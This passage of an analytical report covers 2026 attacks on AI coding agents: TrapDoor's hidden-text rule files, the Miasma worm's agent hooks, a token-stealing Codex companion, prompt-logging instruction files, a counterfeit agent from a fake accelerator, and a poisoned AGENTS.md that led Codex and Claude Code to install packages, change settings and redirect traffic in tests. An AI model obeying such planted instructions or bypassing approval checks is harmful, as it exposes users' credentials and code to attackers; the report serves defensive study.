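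The attack was also fairly easy to recognise. The first version asked Claude to write that a prompt injection had succeeded. The instructions were in visible text, and Claude's task was to look for problems in a change that visibly removed the project's real documentation. A developer's agent that loads an already poisoned CLAUDE.md at the start of a session does not see the earlier version, and its task is usually something other than reviewing changes.

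Two refusals by one model in one project don't show how often models refuse. In Khan's tests, an earlier Claude model complied every time. His injected title contained only an ordinary-looking request to install a package, and the harmful code was in a script that Claude never read.

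## May and June 2026: malware that writes rule files and agent settings

In May 2026 an attacker published 34 malicious packages that stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys from developers, a campaign that Socket discovered and named TrapDoor. Some of the packages also wrote rule files with hidden instructions for coding agents, much as Pillar Security had demonstrated the year before. In June a worm called Miasma, which spreads using stolen credentials, added settings to more than 120 GitHub repositories so that opening one of them in an editor or coding agent could start a credential stealer. Nearly all of these settings worked without a decision by the model, whereas TrapDoor's rule files could do harm only if a model followed them.

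### What the TrapDoor packages stole

The packages were on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Across npm, PyPI, and Crates.io* (NewMaxx, 2026) points out that this attacker wrote new packages with names that would attract certain developers. For example, anyone who installs wallet-security-checker probably has a cryptocurrency wallet on the same machine. The Nx attackers had instead hijacked a popular tool.

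The malicious code ran at a different point on each registry. In the npm packages, an install script ran it during installation. In the PyPI packages, it ran when a program loaded the package, then downloaded more code from the attacker's website, so the attacker could change that code without publishing a new version. In the Rust packages, it ran while the developer's project was compiling. It searched for wallets for the Sui and Aptos blockchains, encrypted what it found and uploaded it to Gists, GitHub's service for sharing text snippets.

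### From installation to a "security scan"

Only the npm packages wrote rule files. Their shared program, trap-core.js, is about 1,150 lines long, according to Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign*. From installation to the last stage, the attack was supposed to go as follows:

1. The developer installs a package, and its install script starts trap-core.js.
2. The program collects SSH keys, cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, browser data and wallets.
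3. It contacts AWS and GitHub to check which of the stolen credentials still work.
4. It arranges to run again later, for instance through scheduled jobs, the terminal's startup files and a hook that runs whenever the developer uploads code. It also tries the stolen SSH keys on other machines.
5. It writes a .cursorrules file and a CLAUDE.md file in the project folder, with instructions in zero-width characters.
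6. Some time afterwards, the developer opens the project in Cursor or Claude Code, and the agent loads the file as standing instructions.
7. The hidden text asks the agent to run a "security scan". If the model obeys, the scan finds secrets on the machine and sends them out.

Ordinary code carries out the first five steps, and the attacker has the developer's credentials by the end of the third. The scheduled jobs can also look for new credentials later without using a model. On a machine where the package had run, the rule files therefore gave the attacker little that the rest of the program didn't. The planted tool server in SANDWORM_MODE had likewise added little.

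Unlike the malware's other parts, however, a rule file can spread through the project. If the developer commits it, it reaches colleagues who never installed the package, and it may remain after the developer has removed everything else. Phoenix recommends checking for such files along with the scheduled jobs and altered startup files.

### Start dates and version counts

The Hacker News (2026) dates the earliest activity to 22 May at 20:20 UTC and counts more than 34 packages and 384 versions. Phoenix found an earlier package, crypto-credential-scanner, from 19 May. Its tables divide the npm packages into 11 aimed at cryptocurrency developers, which first appeared between 19 and 21 May, and 10 aimed at AI and general developers, which appeared on 22 and 23 May. The date in The Hacker News may therefore mark the start of the second group.

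The earlier date, Tuesday 19 May, weakens Notebookcheck's claim that the attacker deliberately struck at the weekend. The later date, 22 May, was a Friday.

Phoenix's version counts are also inconsistent. Its summary gives 335 versions on npm, 10 on PyPI and 6 on Crates.io, which add up to 351, although it reports a total of 384. Its detailed tables list 368 npm versions, which would make the total 384, so 335 is probably a mistake. According to NewMaxx, Socket's post gave both 34 and 36 as the number of packages.

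The number of people affected is unknown, and these figures don't measure it. Most of the npm packages went through 15 to 20 versions within days, so the count of 384 versions mainly reflects how often the attacker revised the code. Notebookcheck reports that Socket's median detection time was 5 minutes and 27 seconds, but detection doesn't remove a package, and some were still available when Phoenix did its analysis.

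Phoenix associates trap-core.js and the planted rule files with the second of the two groups of npm packages, which suggests that the attacker added them to a theft campaign already under way. Phoenix's account isn't entirely consistent, because elsewhere it describes trap-core.js as the program behind all the npm packages.

### The pull requests

The attacker also tried to get rule files into other people's projects without using a malicious package. They opened pull requests from the GitHub account ddjidd564 on six open-source AI projects: browser-use, LangChain, Langflow, LlamaIndex, MetaGPT and OpenHands, which is a coding agent. The title presented the change as documentation, a .cursorrules file "with dev standards and build verification". Each file referred to a configuration file on the attacker's website and contained the marker P-2024-001, which Phoenix also found elsewhere in the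 campaign.

If the file had been merged, everyone who copied the project afterwards would have received it. Phoenix warns that those developers' machines could have been infected without their installing a malicious package. Their agents would have had to obey the file, since a .cursorrules file can't run anything by itself. The file referred to an outside configuration file, whose contents the attacker could have changed after the merge without another review. Invariant Labs had shown the same weakness in tool descriptions that change after approval.

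GitHub displayed its hidden-text warning on at least one of the pull requests, which gave any maintainer who saw it good reason to be suspicious. GitHub advises reviewers to verify that hidden characters are necessary, and an English list of coding standards seems unlikely to need any. The warning could not help developers when trap-core.js had written the file directly to their disks.

Nobody has reported that a project merged one of the files. On 26 May, Notebookcheck treated the pull requests as still open and interpreted them as a test of whether code review would catch such a file. An unmerged file can still reach a model if the project uses an agent to review pull requests. This happened at ambient-code/platform, where Claude rejected the replaced CLAUDE.md, but nobody has reported it happening with these pull requests.

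### The attacker's design document

The attacker's website also hosted a document called AUDIT-MATRIX.md, which outlines a "Universal AI Agent Extraction Framework". In the plan, an agent first checks what it can do on the machine, then extracts data. The plan also includes a "self-replication fallback" that would spread the attack. A section on disguise pairs each kind of theft with an innocent-sounding task, such as a wallet safety check, a cloud settings review or a security audit.

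The attacker wrote that the framework was only partly implemented, so TrapDoor may not have done all of this. According to Phoenix, Socket's analysis of the packages confirmed several parts of the framework, including the file searches, the disguised wording, the .cursorrules files and the use of remote configuration. Phoenix does not list self-replication among the confirmed parts. The table separates the working code from the rest.

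| Part of the campaign | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stealing credentials and wallets | Working code in the published packages |
| Checking AWS and GitHub tokens | Working code in the npm program |
| Writing rule files with hidden text | Working code in the npm program |
| An agent running the "security scan" | Instructions in the files, but no reported case of an agent obeying |
| Agents spreading the attack further | A plan in the design document, with no reported case |

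The document is better evidence of intent than of capability. In the section on disguise, the attacker explains that the security tasks are a cover for theft. This rules out the defence that a clumsy developer really wanted agents to look for exposed passwords, which someone might have argued if investigators had only the rule files.

### Did any agent obey?

There is no known case of an agent following TrapDoor's hidden instructions. Phoenix writes that such instructions "fire automatically" and lists active exploitation as confirmed. Agents load rule files automatically but don't necessarily follow them. "Exploitation" can fairly describe the working theft code on public registries, but that code isn't evidence that an agent followed the instructions.

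The instructions might often have failed, for two reasons. First, a "security scan" that sends passwords to a stranger may provoke refusals, as the supposed penetration test did in the Nx attack. Second, Phoenix lists four zero-width characters, so the text must have been encoded, and models in Graves's tests seldom obeyed text hidden this way unless they were given a hint. Phoenix doesn't explain the attacker's encoding or say whether the visible part of the file gave a hint.

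However, the hidden text was in a file that agents treat as the developer's standing instructions, and Pillar's demonstration had succeeded that way. Testing the actual files on the agents of May 2026 would provide better evidence than either comparison.

### Miasma puts its launchers in the repository

On 3 June 2026 Miasma spread both through 57 malicious packages published on npm and through files added directly to projects' source code on GitHub. SafeDep, which sells tools for checking software packages, describes the worm in *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*. Its main example is mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on web pages.

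The attacker's commit had the title of a routine dependency update but updated no dependencies. It added a 4.3-megabyte file of scrambled code (the dropper). It also changed or created five small configuration files, each of which could start the dropper. The same commit appeared in four more of the maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds, so a program almost certainly made the changes.

The dropper decrypts a credential stealer and, after downloading Bun if necessary, uses that program to run the stealer's JavaScript. The stealer looks for npm and GitHub tokens and for credentials to cloud services such as AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and uploads what it finds to public repositories in accounts the attacker controls. It can use any stolen GitHub token to add the same files to every repository the token gives write access to.

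Other infected repositories contained two more kinds of launcher, for the package managers Composer and Bundler, which brings the total in SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* to seven:

| Program | What starts the dropper | Must a model follow an instruction to run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook at the start of a session | No |
| Gemini CLI | A hook at the start of a session | No |
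| VS Code | A task that runs when the folder opens | No |
| npm | The project's test command | No |
| Composer (PHP) | A command that runs when dependencies are installed | No |
| Bundler (Ruby) | A command that runs when dependencies are installed | No |
| Cursor | A rule file that asks the agent to run the dropper | Yes |

The Cursor rule applied to every file in the project and was in plain English, with no hidden characters. It instructed the agent to run the dropper to set up the project, supposedly to ensure proper integration with the editor. Like Adnan Khan's injected title for Cline's agent, it contained one ordinary-looking instruction to run code, and the harmful actions were in that code. SafeDep's report on the incident doesn't include a test of whether Cursor's agent complied.

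The test command is a less obvious risk for agents. After fixing a bug, a model will often run the project's tests to check its work. In an infected project, that would start the dropper, even though the model had been given no malicious instruction to refuse.

### Why the difference between hooks and rules matters

SafeDep writes that Miasma's configuration files make agents run the stealer. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the agent program runs it through a hook before the model can refuse, so better training against prompt injection would not stop it. Requiring the user to approve the model's commands would not stop it either, because the command doesn't come from the model.

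Both of those defences can work against the Cursor rule. The model may notice that a supposed setup step runs several megabytes of scrambled code, and the program may ask the user before running the command. If the attack succeeds, the agent's request to run the dropper should also appear in the session. A hook leaves no such request, so an investigator would have to check the settings file or the programs the editor started.

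Hooks are easier to find before they run, however, because they are in known files with a fixed structure. A scanner can list every command in those files and report any new one without judging whether it is malicious. Rules are harder to scan because the same request can be worded in many ways, and genuine rule files also contain many instructions to run setup scripts. If a scanner reported every such instruction, developers would soon stop reading its warnings.

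Miasma was easy to search for because all seven launchers named the same file. The dropper was too large for GitHub's code search to index, and the attackers recompiled it for different victims, so one copy's fingerprint would not match the next. The small configuration files stayed the same and revealed the campaign. TrapDoor's rule files need to be checked for invisible characters, which would have missed Miasma's rule.

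Reviewers tend to skip these folders because they see them as personal editor preferences. SafeDep advises treating them as executable code, which is right for hooks and tasks and a sensible precaution for rules, even though a rule does nothing until a model acts on it.

### Did the hooks need permission?

Accounts differ on how much a developer had to do to trigger the malware. SafeDep first reported that opening an infected project in VS Code or starting Claude Code there would run the dropper "with no further interaction". A day later, it wrote that in most cases a trust prompt comes first, although developers click through it without reading. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026), an analysis of a later wave for Pillar Security, reports that several of the hooks run with no prompt.

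For Claude Code, SafeDep's second version agrees with Anthropic's documentation, but Fogel's description may still fit many victims. A maintainer who has trusted a folder for months and then downloads the latest changes may see no new trust prompt, and unattended sessions never show one. The project's own contributors are the developers most likely to have an old, trusted copy, and also the most likely to have tokens that can change the project.

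The worm could also avoid the prompt on machines it had already infected. According to Tenable, a security company, it searches the home directory for coding agents' settings files and adds a hook to them. These are the user's personal settings, so the malware would run at the start of sessions in other projects too. SANDWORM_MODE had planted its tool server in the same way, but a hook runs without the model having to follow any instructions.

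### Who was hit

By 5 June SafeDep had found 123 repositories with the Claude Code and Gemini hooks. They included Azure/durabletask, an official Microsoft project, where the attacker used a token stolen from a contributor and backdated the commit to 2020. Fogel says 73 Microsoft repositories were affected. He calls the worm Hades and describes it as the latest version of Miasma.

SafeDep's 11 June follow-up, *Miasma Worm*, reports that 86 of the original 123 repositories still contained the dropper. Owners had cleaned 21, and the other 16 were no longer public. A new search happened to bring the number of infected repositories back to 123, with the dropper on 665 branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The owners included a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange and students at the University of Chile.

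Many owners had apparently cleaned only the main branch, but the attackers had put the files on every branch they could reach. They had also dated the commits to match the surrounding history. All but three of the 808 malicious commits that SafeDep catalogued used a real maintainer's name and email address, so looking for unfamiliar authors would not have exposed them.

One victim was Ionut-Cristian Florescu, who maintains mantine-datatable. GitHub suspended his account during the incident, and his wife had to publish the warning for him. Florescu complained that GitHub had disabled Microsoft's infected repositories but left his online, where he couldn't get in to repair them. GitHub's logs later showed that the attacker had used a token issued to his GitHub command-line program in January. He had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but the January token still worked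 because he hadn't revoked the program's overall authorisation.

SafeDep thinks a compromised package most likely stole that token weeks earlier, during an attack on the TanStack libraries. If so, the best-documented infection in the campaign began with an ordinary package installation, without involving a coding agent. SafeDep's two reports on the worm don't identify any developer whose machine it infected through one of the seven launchers. This may be because such infections are hard to trace, since a victim would have little reason to connect a stolen token with a folder opened the week before.

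The number of people at risk was also smaller than the projects' popularity suggests. The npm packages for mantine-datatable were clean, and most people who use a library install the package and never open its source code. Miasma threatened people who did open the source, mainly contributors and developers investigating a bug. This group is small but useful to a worm that needs tokens with permission to change code.

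### Theft and experiment

TrapDoor's attacker wanted money, judging by the package names, the searches for Sui and Aptos wallets and the testing of stolen tokens. Checking whether a token works is useful to a thief who plans to use or sell it, but adds nothing to a demonstration. Stolen cryptocurrency is very hard to recover. NewMaxx notes that Socket's report included none of the attacker's wallet addresses, so outsiders could not use the report to trace any proceeds.

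The rule files look like an experiment alongside this theft. They seem to have arrived with the second group of packages, they duplicated what the code had already done, and the document behind them was unfinished. The pull requests look more serious, because they contained no malicious package and could succeed only through an agent. The attacker evidently thought the method was promising enough to try on six well-known projects, but there is no sign that it worked on any of them.

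Miasma's operators also sought credentials. SafeDep lists cloud and developer accounts as targets and doesn't mention wallets. The worm stole GitHub tokens and used them to spread. The attackers seem to have enjoyed being recognised. They described some repositories of stolen data as "Miasma - The Spreading Blight" and gave others a slogan, written in reverse, announcing the return of Shai-Hulud. The worm shares code with the Shai-Hulud family, but SafeDep found several accounts receiving stolen data and leaves open whether they belonged to one operation or to parallel ones.

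Agent settings were a main route for Miasma. An earlier version had added files for Claude Code and VS Code, and the June version also targeted Gemini CLI and Cursor. The attackers relied on persuading a model only for Cursor, which SafeDep says is because Cursor has no hook that runs shell commands. But in August, *No PR is Safe from Captain Hooks* (Kupchik, 2026) showed that Cursor does load hooks from a project, even from a stranger's pull request during a review, and that these can run commands on the maintainer's machine. The attackers may not have known about Cursor's hooks, or the version they tested may not have supported what they needed.

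## May to November 2026: files that record prompts, a planted AGENTS.md and counterfeit agent tools

In May 2026 Aikido Security, a company that scans packages for malware, found that a popular companion program for Codex was stealing users' login tokens. Later in the year researchers found instruction files that sent developers' prompts to outside services, and a fake investor offering a free coding agent that sent users' files to the attackers. On 22 October Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an agent on a customer's computer that followed a poisoned AGENTS.md file and tried to install malware. Forever Security's software blocked the installation, and nobody knows how the file got there.

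### The Codex companion that stole logins

The companion program, codexui-android, lets developers use Codex remotely through a web page. Aikido's analysis, Eriksen's *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, puts its downloads at 27,000 a week, and The Hacker News (2026) puts them at more than 29,000. The program worked as advertised, and for about a month after its release on npm it did nothing else. New versions then added code that ran at every start, read the file where Codex keeps the user's login, and sent the whole file to an outside server. The theft had gone on for about a month when Aikido shared its findings on 27 May, the date given in Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026).

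The extra code was only in the npm package, so a developer who read the source on GitHub before installing the program would have found nothing wrong. The server's address began with the name of Sentry, an error-reporting service that the program used, so the traffic looked like routine error reports.

Koi Security had said the publisher of the copied Postmark server won users' trust before adding the malicious line. That description fits codexui-android much better, because it had active development, a working product and a month of clean behaviour.

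The author also published two Android apps that install the newest version of the package from npm when they launch, so a check of the apps before publication would catch little. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* gives the two apps more than 60,000 downloads together. Some of npm's weekly downloads may come from phones running these apps, so the figures can't simply be added. The download counts also don't show how many logins were stolen, because the code sent nothing unless the user had signed in to Codex. If they had, it stole their tokens as soon as the program started, without needing a model to follow any instructions. Eriksen doesn't report that anyone used a stolen token.

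Careless telemetry (automatic collection of usage data) is a poor explanation, because a program doesn't need its users' complete login details to count how often they start it, and this one scrambled the details before sending them. The author's comment in the published code reads "Send tokens to our startlog endpoint (always, independent of Sentry)".

It is less certain who added the code. When Aikido asked for an explanation, the author posted that they had lost access to their npm account and wanted the package removed. They later replaced this with a statement that didn't address the findings. The GitHub repository was clean, which fits a hijacker who controlled only the npm account. But the receiving server's name, anyclaw, also appears in the code of the author's Android apps, and a hijacker would have had to keep publishing releases for a month without the author objecting, even though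 the project was active. The author is therefore more likely than a hijacker to have added the code, though Aikido doesn't prove this.

### Why an agent's account and traffic are worth stealing

The stolen file contained an access token, which works like a temporary password, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens. Eriksen says the refresh token doesn't expire, so a thief can impersonate the user indefinitely and do whatever the account allows. Deleting the malicious program doesn't invalidate the stolen tokens.

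Accounts and keys for AI models are also valuable because each request costs money. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that had run for about a month when Amazon disrupted it on 5 November 2026. The attackers used AI agents to collect keys from AI applications exposed on the internet, check that the keys worked and add them to a shared pool. The agents used the pooled keys for the model requests they needed to find more. The campaign targeted web applications, not coding agents, but a key stolen from a developer's machine would serve the same purpose.

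The traffic between an agent and its model can be even more valuable to an attacker than the account. At each step of a task, the agent's program sends the model all the information needed for that step. Users can usually change the internet address it sends this to in the settings. Companies sometimes do so for good reasons, such as to route requests through their own gateway, which keeps records.

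Suppose Mara maintains the tide program, and an attacker changes the address on her machine so that her agent sends its requests to the attacker's server. When she asks the agent to correct a tide time, the server receives her request, her standing instructions, every source file the agent opens, and the token or key for her account. If the server forwards all this to the real model and returns the answer, Mara notices nothing.

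An attacker who controls the address can also have the server reply in place of the model. If the server replies with a request to add "Drink more tea" to the README, the agent's program treats this as the model's decision and carries it out, unless a permission check intervenes. The real model never sees the request and so can't refuse it, whereas most earlier attacks on agents depended on persuading the model.

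### Instruction files that record prompts

An attacker can steal a developer's prompts without controlling the address they are sent to, by making the agent send copies. Mitiga Labs' *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026), a post of 15 June, compares this to a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. Mitiga, a security company, said in the post that it had caught a live instance and would describe it separately.

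The next report, Mitiga Labs' *PromptLogger*, covers six cases from public repositories in which rule files and hooks recorded what passed through a coding agent and sent it to an outside service. The recorded material included prompts, answers, environment variables, tokens and details of how the developers' software was deployed.

Mitiga groups rule files and hooks together, but a hook can record every prompt, while a rule records one only if the model follows it. Neither needs a malicious program on the disk, so Mitiga says the technique involves no malware and often leaves the audit log empty.

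Mitiga's public summary outlines two of the six cases. In one, the rules in a repository for DevOps (deploying and running software) made the agent silently run a command before every response. The command could have recorded every question from anyone who copied the repository and used an agent in it. Theft seems the most likely explanation, because people who collect data for honest reasons usually say so. But "silently" may mean only that the command printed nothing, and a team could have written the rule to log its own work, then published it with the rest of the project.

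That innocent explanation is realistic because companies do record their agents' activity. Elastic, another security company, recommends using Cursor's hooks for this, so that investigators can tell whether a person or a model issued a command. A hook that records an agent's activity is therefore not evidence of theft by itself. Investigators also need to know who receives the data and whether the users know about the recording.

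In the other case, businesses' agent settings leaked the agents' stored notes, their tool servers and details of the companies' infrastructure. Carelessness is the more likely explanation here, because a business has little reason to steal its own infrastructure details, and Mitiga's June research found many people exposing their own secrets by accident. It found more than 1,230 keys and tokens written directly into files, and its verified findings came from people such as DevOps engineers at security companies, start-up founders and doctoral students. An outsider could have added the instructions that caused the leak, but the summary doesn't mention one.

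The summary doesn't describe the other four cases individually, so there is no good basis for calling any of them theft, a test or telemetry. It lists where the data went: Supabase, a hosted database; webhook.site and Pipedream, which receive data and show or forward it; and the messaging service Telegram. A thief or a developer trying out an idea might choose these services for much the same reasons, since they are cheap and their traffic looks ordinary. The low storage limit on anonymous webhook.site addresses suits a short test better than months of spying, though it apparently didn't deter the Nx attackers.

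Mitiga calls the recipients attackers but names no victim in the summary. In its June research, it identified repository owners to warn them but did not measure whether anyone had exploited what it found.

The same research found settings files that sent Claude's traffic to third-party servers. One example also included a setting that approved the agent's actions automatically. Mitiga Labs thinks the number of such files suggests attackers are already intercepting traffic. The number alone is weak evidence, because developers could have chosen many of these servers as gateways, and Mitiga warns that some of the settings it flags are intentional.

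### The accelerator that gave away a coding agent

There is far less doubt that the Apex campaign redirected traffic. Apex Accelerator posed as an investor in Web3 companies, which build products on blockchains. Its website offered investments of $235,000, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026). Apex approached developers of cryptocurrency wallets and trading tools, offered to invest, and told them to run its due diligence program. It also advertised free credits for Claude and Gemini, held events and appeared at TOKEN2049, a large cryptocurrency conference in Singapore.

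The due diligence program, @apexacc/cli, was a working coding agent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm*, draws on research that Elastic published on 12 October and on an entry in the vulnerability database OSV. The attackers had copied an existing agent called Oh My Pi, and 1,351 of the package's 1,363 files were identical to the original. The altered agent did three things that the original did not:

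- It replaced the user's key and address for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. All model requests then went to the attackers' server, while the user still appeared to be using OpenRouter.
- It permanently added the attackers' own tool server to the agent's settings, through which they could place instructions and tool descriptions in every prompt.
- It allowed tool calls to run without asking the user.

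In Elastic's test, the agent read a local file once, and the file's contents then reached the attackers' server. A start-up could have its unpublished code stolen this way, along with any passwords in the files the agent opened.

Apex's offer of free model credits also made the redirection look innocent. A company that pays for its users' requests would naturally send them through its own server, so a user who noticed the unfamiliar address might have accepted it. The attackers didn't need a deceptive prompt because the user had chosen to install their agent.

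The second package, @apexacc/audit, was presented as a tool server with 18 security tools for checking wallets, tokens and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). According to Elastic, all 18 returned invented findings. A start-up that relied on them could have released an unchecked contract. The package was also written to add itself to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf, but a programming error prevented this in some cases.

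Both packages also delivered conventional malware. Ankura (2026), a consultancy, explains that each program contacted the attackers' server when it ran and then downloaded malware for the victim's operating system. On macOS, a fake dialog asked for the administrator password, and a backdoor then waited for commands. On Windows, the malware collected browser data, wallets, messages, screenshots and the settings files of AI tools, including Claude and Cursor. The attackers had used the method before, in three other packages that SafeDep linked to the same operation in late July. Those packages installed a program that steals data from Macs.

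According to OSV, the harmful functions of @apexacc/cli started when the user ran the agent, not when they installed it. Blocking install scripts, a common precaution against attacks like the one on Nx, would therefore not have stopped it. The package was still available on npm on 16 October, four days after Elastic's report. By 19 October, The Hacker News could no longer find either package.

Judging by the malware, Apex's operators almost certainly wanted money and credentials, and their choice of cryptocurrency companies fits that aim. What they did with the diverted prompts and code is less clear. They may have searched the prompts and code for wallet keys, or used their control of the agent mainly as another way into the machine. Neither Cornelißen nor Ankura names a victim or estimates how many people ran the programs.

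Xygeni's *EVMDeFi npm Typosquatting Attack Steals Developer Keys* describes a counterfeit agent that came before Apex. The npm package, from 1 April, was based on leaked Claude Code source code and had a version number matched to a genuine release. It sent users to a false login address, redirected their model traffic, and collected SSH keys and passwords.

Other attackers have posed as security experts. Xygeni's *AuditorTrap* covers 22 npm packages published under invented brands such as Crypto Security Guild, with tool names designed to look useful to an agent. Eight of the packages stole credentials. The publisher's account, ddjidd5640, differs by one digit from the GitHub account behind TrapDoor's pull requests, so the same person may be responsible for both.

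### The AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

The discovery that Forever Security reported on 22 October began with a routine alert, when its software stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The package belongs to a campaign called MALFEX. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports that the campaign's operators had published eight packages since August 2023.

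Forever Security traced the agent's instruction to an unusual source, an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, which the agent was using as its working folder. The 13-kilobyte file was disguised as ordinary engineering notes and aimed at Codex. The agent was following it when the software intervened. No malicious code ran, and the customer isn't known to have lost anything.

If this account is right, it is the clearest case so far of an agent following a poisoned rule file that an attacker had left on a real user's machine. TrapDoor's rule files are not known to have worked, and Claude had rejected the CLAUDE.md file at ambient-code/platform. But the evidence comes from one company, which sells the product that blocked the attack. The customer is anonymous, and no outside investigator has confirmed the incident.

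The title of Forever's report includes "Attackers Are Dropping Agent Instructions Into Your Downloads Folder From the Web", which goes further than the evidence. The company could not find out how the file had arrived, as David (2026) also points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, so the web route is Forever's reconstruction. A web page can set a text file's name and contents and save it to the Downloads folder without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before running a program from the internet, but a text file isn't a program, so it doesn't trigger that request.

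The reconstruction is technically sound. The news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration in which a web page delivered a harmless file this way, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. But the demonstration shows only that a website could have delivered the file. The customer might also have unpacked somebody's project in the folder, or an agent working there might have downloaded the file. Malware already on the machine could also have written it, as TrapDoor's packages did in project folders. Nobody has yet found a web page that distributes such files, so all these explanations are still possible.

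### What the laboratory tests added

Forever then tested the method in two ways, and press reports sometimes mix the results with the incident. The table keeps the three apart.

| | Customer's machine | Codex test | Claude Code test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the file | Unknown attacker | The same attacker | Forever's researchers |
| What it asked the agent to do | Install function-color | Change Codex's settings and install a package | Send model requests to another server |
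| What happened | The agent tried, and Forever's software blocked it | The package ran in more than 90% of attempts | The agent complied in about 50% of attempts |

The researchers opened Codex in a Downloads folder containing the planted AGENTS.md file and gave it an unrelated task. Before starting the task, Codex added a server to its own settings and installed the package. Those settings apply to every project on the computer, so every later session would also start the attacker's command. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

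Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* adds that most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, inside an isolated virtual machine. The 90% therefore measures how well the attacker's text persuaded Codex and provides little evidence of how reliably the malware works. The article doesn't give the number of attempts.

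The researchers think the file's length and dull tone helped the attack, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Like the title that Adnan Khan injected into Cline's bug reports, the text made a dangerous installation look like normal preparation for a task. A person skimming the 13 kilobytes of engineering advice could easily miss the instruction to install the package.

Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers instead wrote a CLAUDE.md file that presented a new address for model requests as the company's internal gateway. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like this, and often refuses if it looks wrong, but it complied about half the time. It then sent the user's login token to the researchers' server with its requests. When the researchers used the token with Anthropic's real service, it treated them as the user.

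The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the researchers' server could pose as the model and have the program run commands outside its sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain them. The file also instructed Claude Code to immediately start a second agent, which would connect through the new address. This let the researchers run code within the same session in about a fifth of their tests. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that Claude Code processed remote code at a rate of 50%, but in Help Net Security's more detailed account, that figure refers to the change of address.

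The two files had different authors and contained different requests, so the two success rates don't show that Claude Code is nearly twice as safe as Codex. The researchers' file may have been less persuasive than the attacker's. A fair comparison would give both agents the same request in the same words.

### How many people could the attack reach?

About half of Forever's customers have run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The customers are companies, so this could mean that one employee at each of those companies did it once. Clubic reports that Claude Code had started in that folder more than 1,300 times. About a quarter of agent sessions open a web browser.

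The attack requires somebody to start an agent in the folder where the file is, so Forever Security's claim that everyone who runs these assistants and uses a browser is exposed is too broad. Most developers can easily avoid starting an agent there, as Forever recommends. The quarter of sessions with a browser matters more for the future, because an agent that visits websites on its own could pick up the file while nobody is watching.

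The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agent is doing what its makers designed it to do.

### Who planted the file?

On the customer's machine, the file led the agent to try to install malware. In the laboratory, it also got Codex to change its settings so that the attacker's command would run again. A legitimate project would have no reason to include instructions that do either. The file's origin is less clear than its purpose, but it was most likely written by one of the people behind MALFEX, since an outsider would gain little from spreading someone else's malicious package.

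A test is possible but less likely. A company might use a package known to be malicious to check whether a security product blocks it. But Forever says nobody at the customer had put the file there, and a tester would have little need for 13 kilobytes of convincing engineering advice to set off an alarm. The attacker seems to have written the text for an agent that would refuse a blunt request, and the text usually worked in Forever's tests.

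## How often agents obey, how common poisoned files are, and what vendors changed

In tests published in 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot carried out 41% to 84% of the commands researchers had planted in rule files. In November 2026, other researchers replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub against five current models, and four of the models carried out none. The two tests differed in their wording, their models, and the agents' tasks and permissions. A developer's chance of being harmed also depends on how often agents encounter such text, so neither result is an estimate of that chance.

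### Commands in rule files

The 2025 figures come from AIShellJack, a test program that Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Your AI, My Shell*. They started with a public library of security tests for Linux, each imitating one step of a break-in, such as listing environment variables or creating a user account. They turned the tests into 314 instructions and removed words such as "steal". They then inserted the instructions into five rule files from a popular online collection, introducing each as a required first step for debugging. AIShellJack opened a real project, prompted the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) and recorded the commands the agent ran.

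The table gives the results for one TypeScript project.

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The editor affected how often agents obeyed at least as much as the model did. Gemini obeyed almost twice as often in Cursor as in Copilot, and it obeyed more often than Claude in one editor and less often in the other. Across the five projects, Cursor with automatic model choice obeyed 66.9% to 84.1% of the time.

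The conditions favoured the attacker, because Liu and colleagues turned off all approval requests. They ran each test only once and counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that partly matched the planted one, although a manual check of 339 results suggested that about 90% of the successes had completed the whole action. A developer might also run many of the commands for good reasons. Cursor obeyed 91% of the instructions to look around the system but only 56% of those to send data out, which made up just nine of the 314.

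The results also depended heavily on the introduction. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, changing the developer's request made little difference, but two plainer introductions cut successes to one and zero. The 84% is therefore the rate for a text that already worked, not for planted instructions in general. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) repeats the 41% to 84% range, but summarises the same tests and adds no evidence about newer models.

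### Setup instructions in a README

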